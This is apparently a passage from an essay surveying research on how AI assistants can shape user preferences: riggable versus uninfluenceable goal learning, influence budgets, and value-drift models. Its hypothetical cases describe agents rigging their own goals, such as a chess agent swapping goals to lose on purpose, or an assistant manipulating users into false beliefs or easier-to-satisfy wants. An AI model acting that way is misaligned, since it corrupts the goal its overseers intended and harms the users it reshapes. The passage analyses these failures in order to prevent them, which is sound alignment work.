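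An unriggable process never leads an optimal agent to a sacrifice like the child's, but it can still give the agent the wrong goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should try to win with whichever color it gets. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it aims for a white win when it plays black and a black win when it plays white. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the goals, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

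Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process defined over a large enough set of possible environments makes the same behavior optimal. This applies even to the chess player that loses on purpose, so an uninfluenceable process doesn't guarantee the intended goal.

When a user's preferences are fixed in advance, an assistant that treats her answers only as evidence about those preferences is uninfluenceable, meaning that its actions cannot change the goal it is learning. If her preferences can change in response to what it does, an assistant that adopts whatever she wants at the end may be able to choose its own goal by changing her. Armstrong and colleagues propose that the assistant instead pursue the goal she would have given if nobody had turned it on. They compare this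 to telling an agent to maximise the reward that would have been written in an envelope an hour from now if the agent had been left off. The agent can write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

This prevents the assistant from changing its goal but doesn't protect the person. If Derek would have written "make me a poet", the assistant still has a reason to make him a miserable poet. The remedy also conflicts with correcting the assistant later. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so the designer has to decide a great deal beforehand.

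### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran question whether there is an untouched preference to protect. They argue that people form many of their preferences by acting, using tools and answering questions, so any assistant that people use for long will take part in forming them. Their proposal, "Constructive Alignment", is to pursue the user's estimated well-being while limiting how the assistant may change her. It has five requirements:

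- The assistant shouldn't set her short-term wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- At the end, she should endorse what happened.
- Her preferences should stay close to those she would have had under a baseline policy.
- Her factual errors shouldn't grow.
- When the assistant is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Requiring Bob's endorsement at the end doesn't protect him, because he is delighted once he holds the false belief. The requirement about factual errors does protect him, and it still allows the trainer to nudge Diana. Adding beliefs to the model therefore distinguishes the two cases, which the scores alone could not do. But the requirement wouldn't stop a video service from giving someone a taste for ever shorter clips, since that involves no false belief.

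Limiting influence directly could cover such cases. For a policy $\pi$ and a baseline $\pi_0$, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance $d$ between the average preferences under each, and they cap both the total and the value in any round:

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_t\Delta_t\le B,\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}.$$

As written, this limit has three weaknesses. First, it uses averages, which can hide influence. An assistant that is equally likely to push a user toward either of two opposite extremes may leave the average unchanged. Second, the cap $\delta_{\max}$ is supposed to limit the speed of change, but it allows a sudden jump of up to $\delta_{\max}$. Third, a small lasting change counts again every round, so a shift of 0.01 uses up a budget of 10 in 1,000 days, even if it leaves the user better off.

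Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that if the baseline is no intervention, the limit protects existing preferences even when they reflect addiction or discrimination. They reply that the baseline can depend on the setting, so an AI tutor might have a human tutor as its baseline. Choosing the baseline is then a moral decision, which they leave to the designer along with the limits $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$. They say they aim to make such decisions explicit.

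### Following norms as they change

Tomašev and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that an assistant holds people to values they would otherwise have outgrown. They cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change people's values in ways they can't foresee, and Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and future selves. If we weight Bob's preferences this way and count only his starting and final ones, always showing him conspiracy theories scores highest once the final ones get more than 55% of the weight.

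In their model, the values that suit current conditions drift at speed $v$. A user learns from her surroundings at rate $w$, while the assistant pulls her with strength $\alpha$ toward its record of her past values, which it updates at rate $\lambda$. If the drift is steady, the gap between her values and the suitable ones settles at

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With the default settings of $v=0.002$, $w=0.05$ and $\alpha=\lambda=0.1$, the gap is 0.08, twice what it would be without the assistant's pull. If the record updated ten times as fast, the gap would be 0.044. Tomašev and colleagues also propose weakening the pull whenever the gap grows. After a sudden change in norms, the record must update faster too, or it will later pull the user back toward her old values.

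The conclusion depends on norms moving in the right direction. If a society is abandoning protections for human rights, an assistant that holds people to their earlier values may do some good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model can't distinguish harmful drift from helpful adaptation. Their remedy has the same difficulty, since an assistant can't measure the gap without some estimate of which values are suitable. The model also omits the problem Carroll and colleagues describe. Its assistant pulls users toward a record of the past but never plans to make them easier to satisfy, so faster updating looks safer in the model than it might be in an assistant that maximises satisfaction.

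The natural-shifts objective is a partial compromise, because it follows changes that would have happened anyway but not those the assistant caused. It would let an assistant keep up with a user whose values change with her society, without giving it credit for converting Bob. But it would also give a tutor no credit for interests that a student developed only because of the tutor, and it wouldn't help Derek. It also requires knowing what a person would have wanted without the assistant. A randomised trial can estimate that for a group by withholding the assistant from some people, but it can't show what any one user would have wanted.
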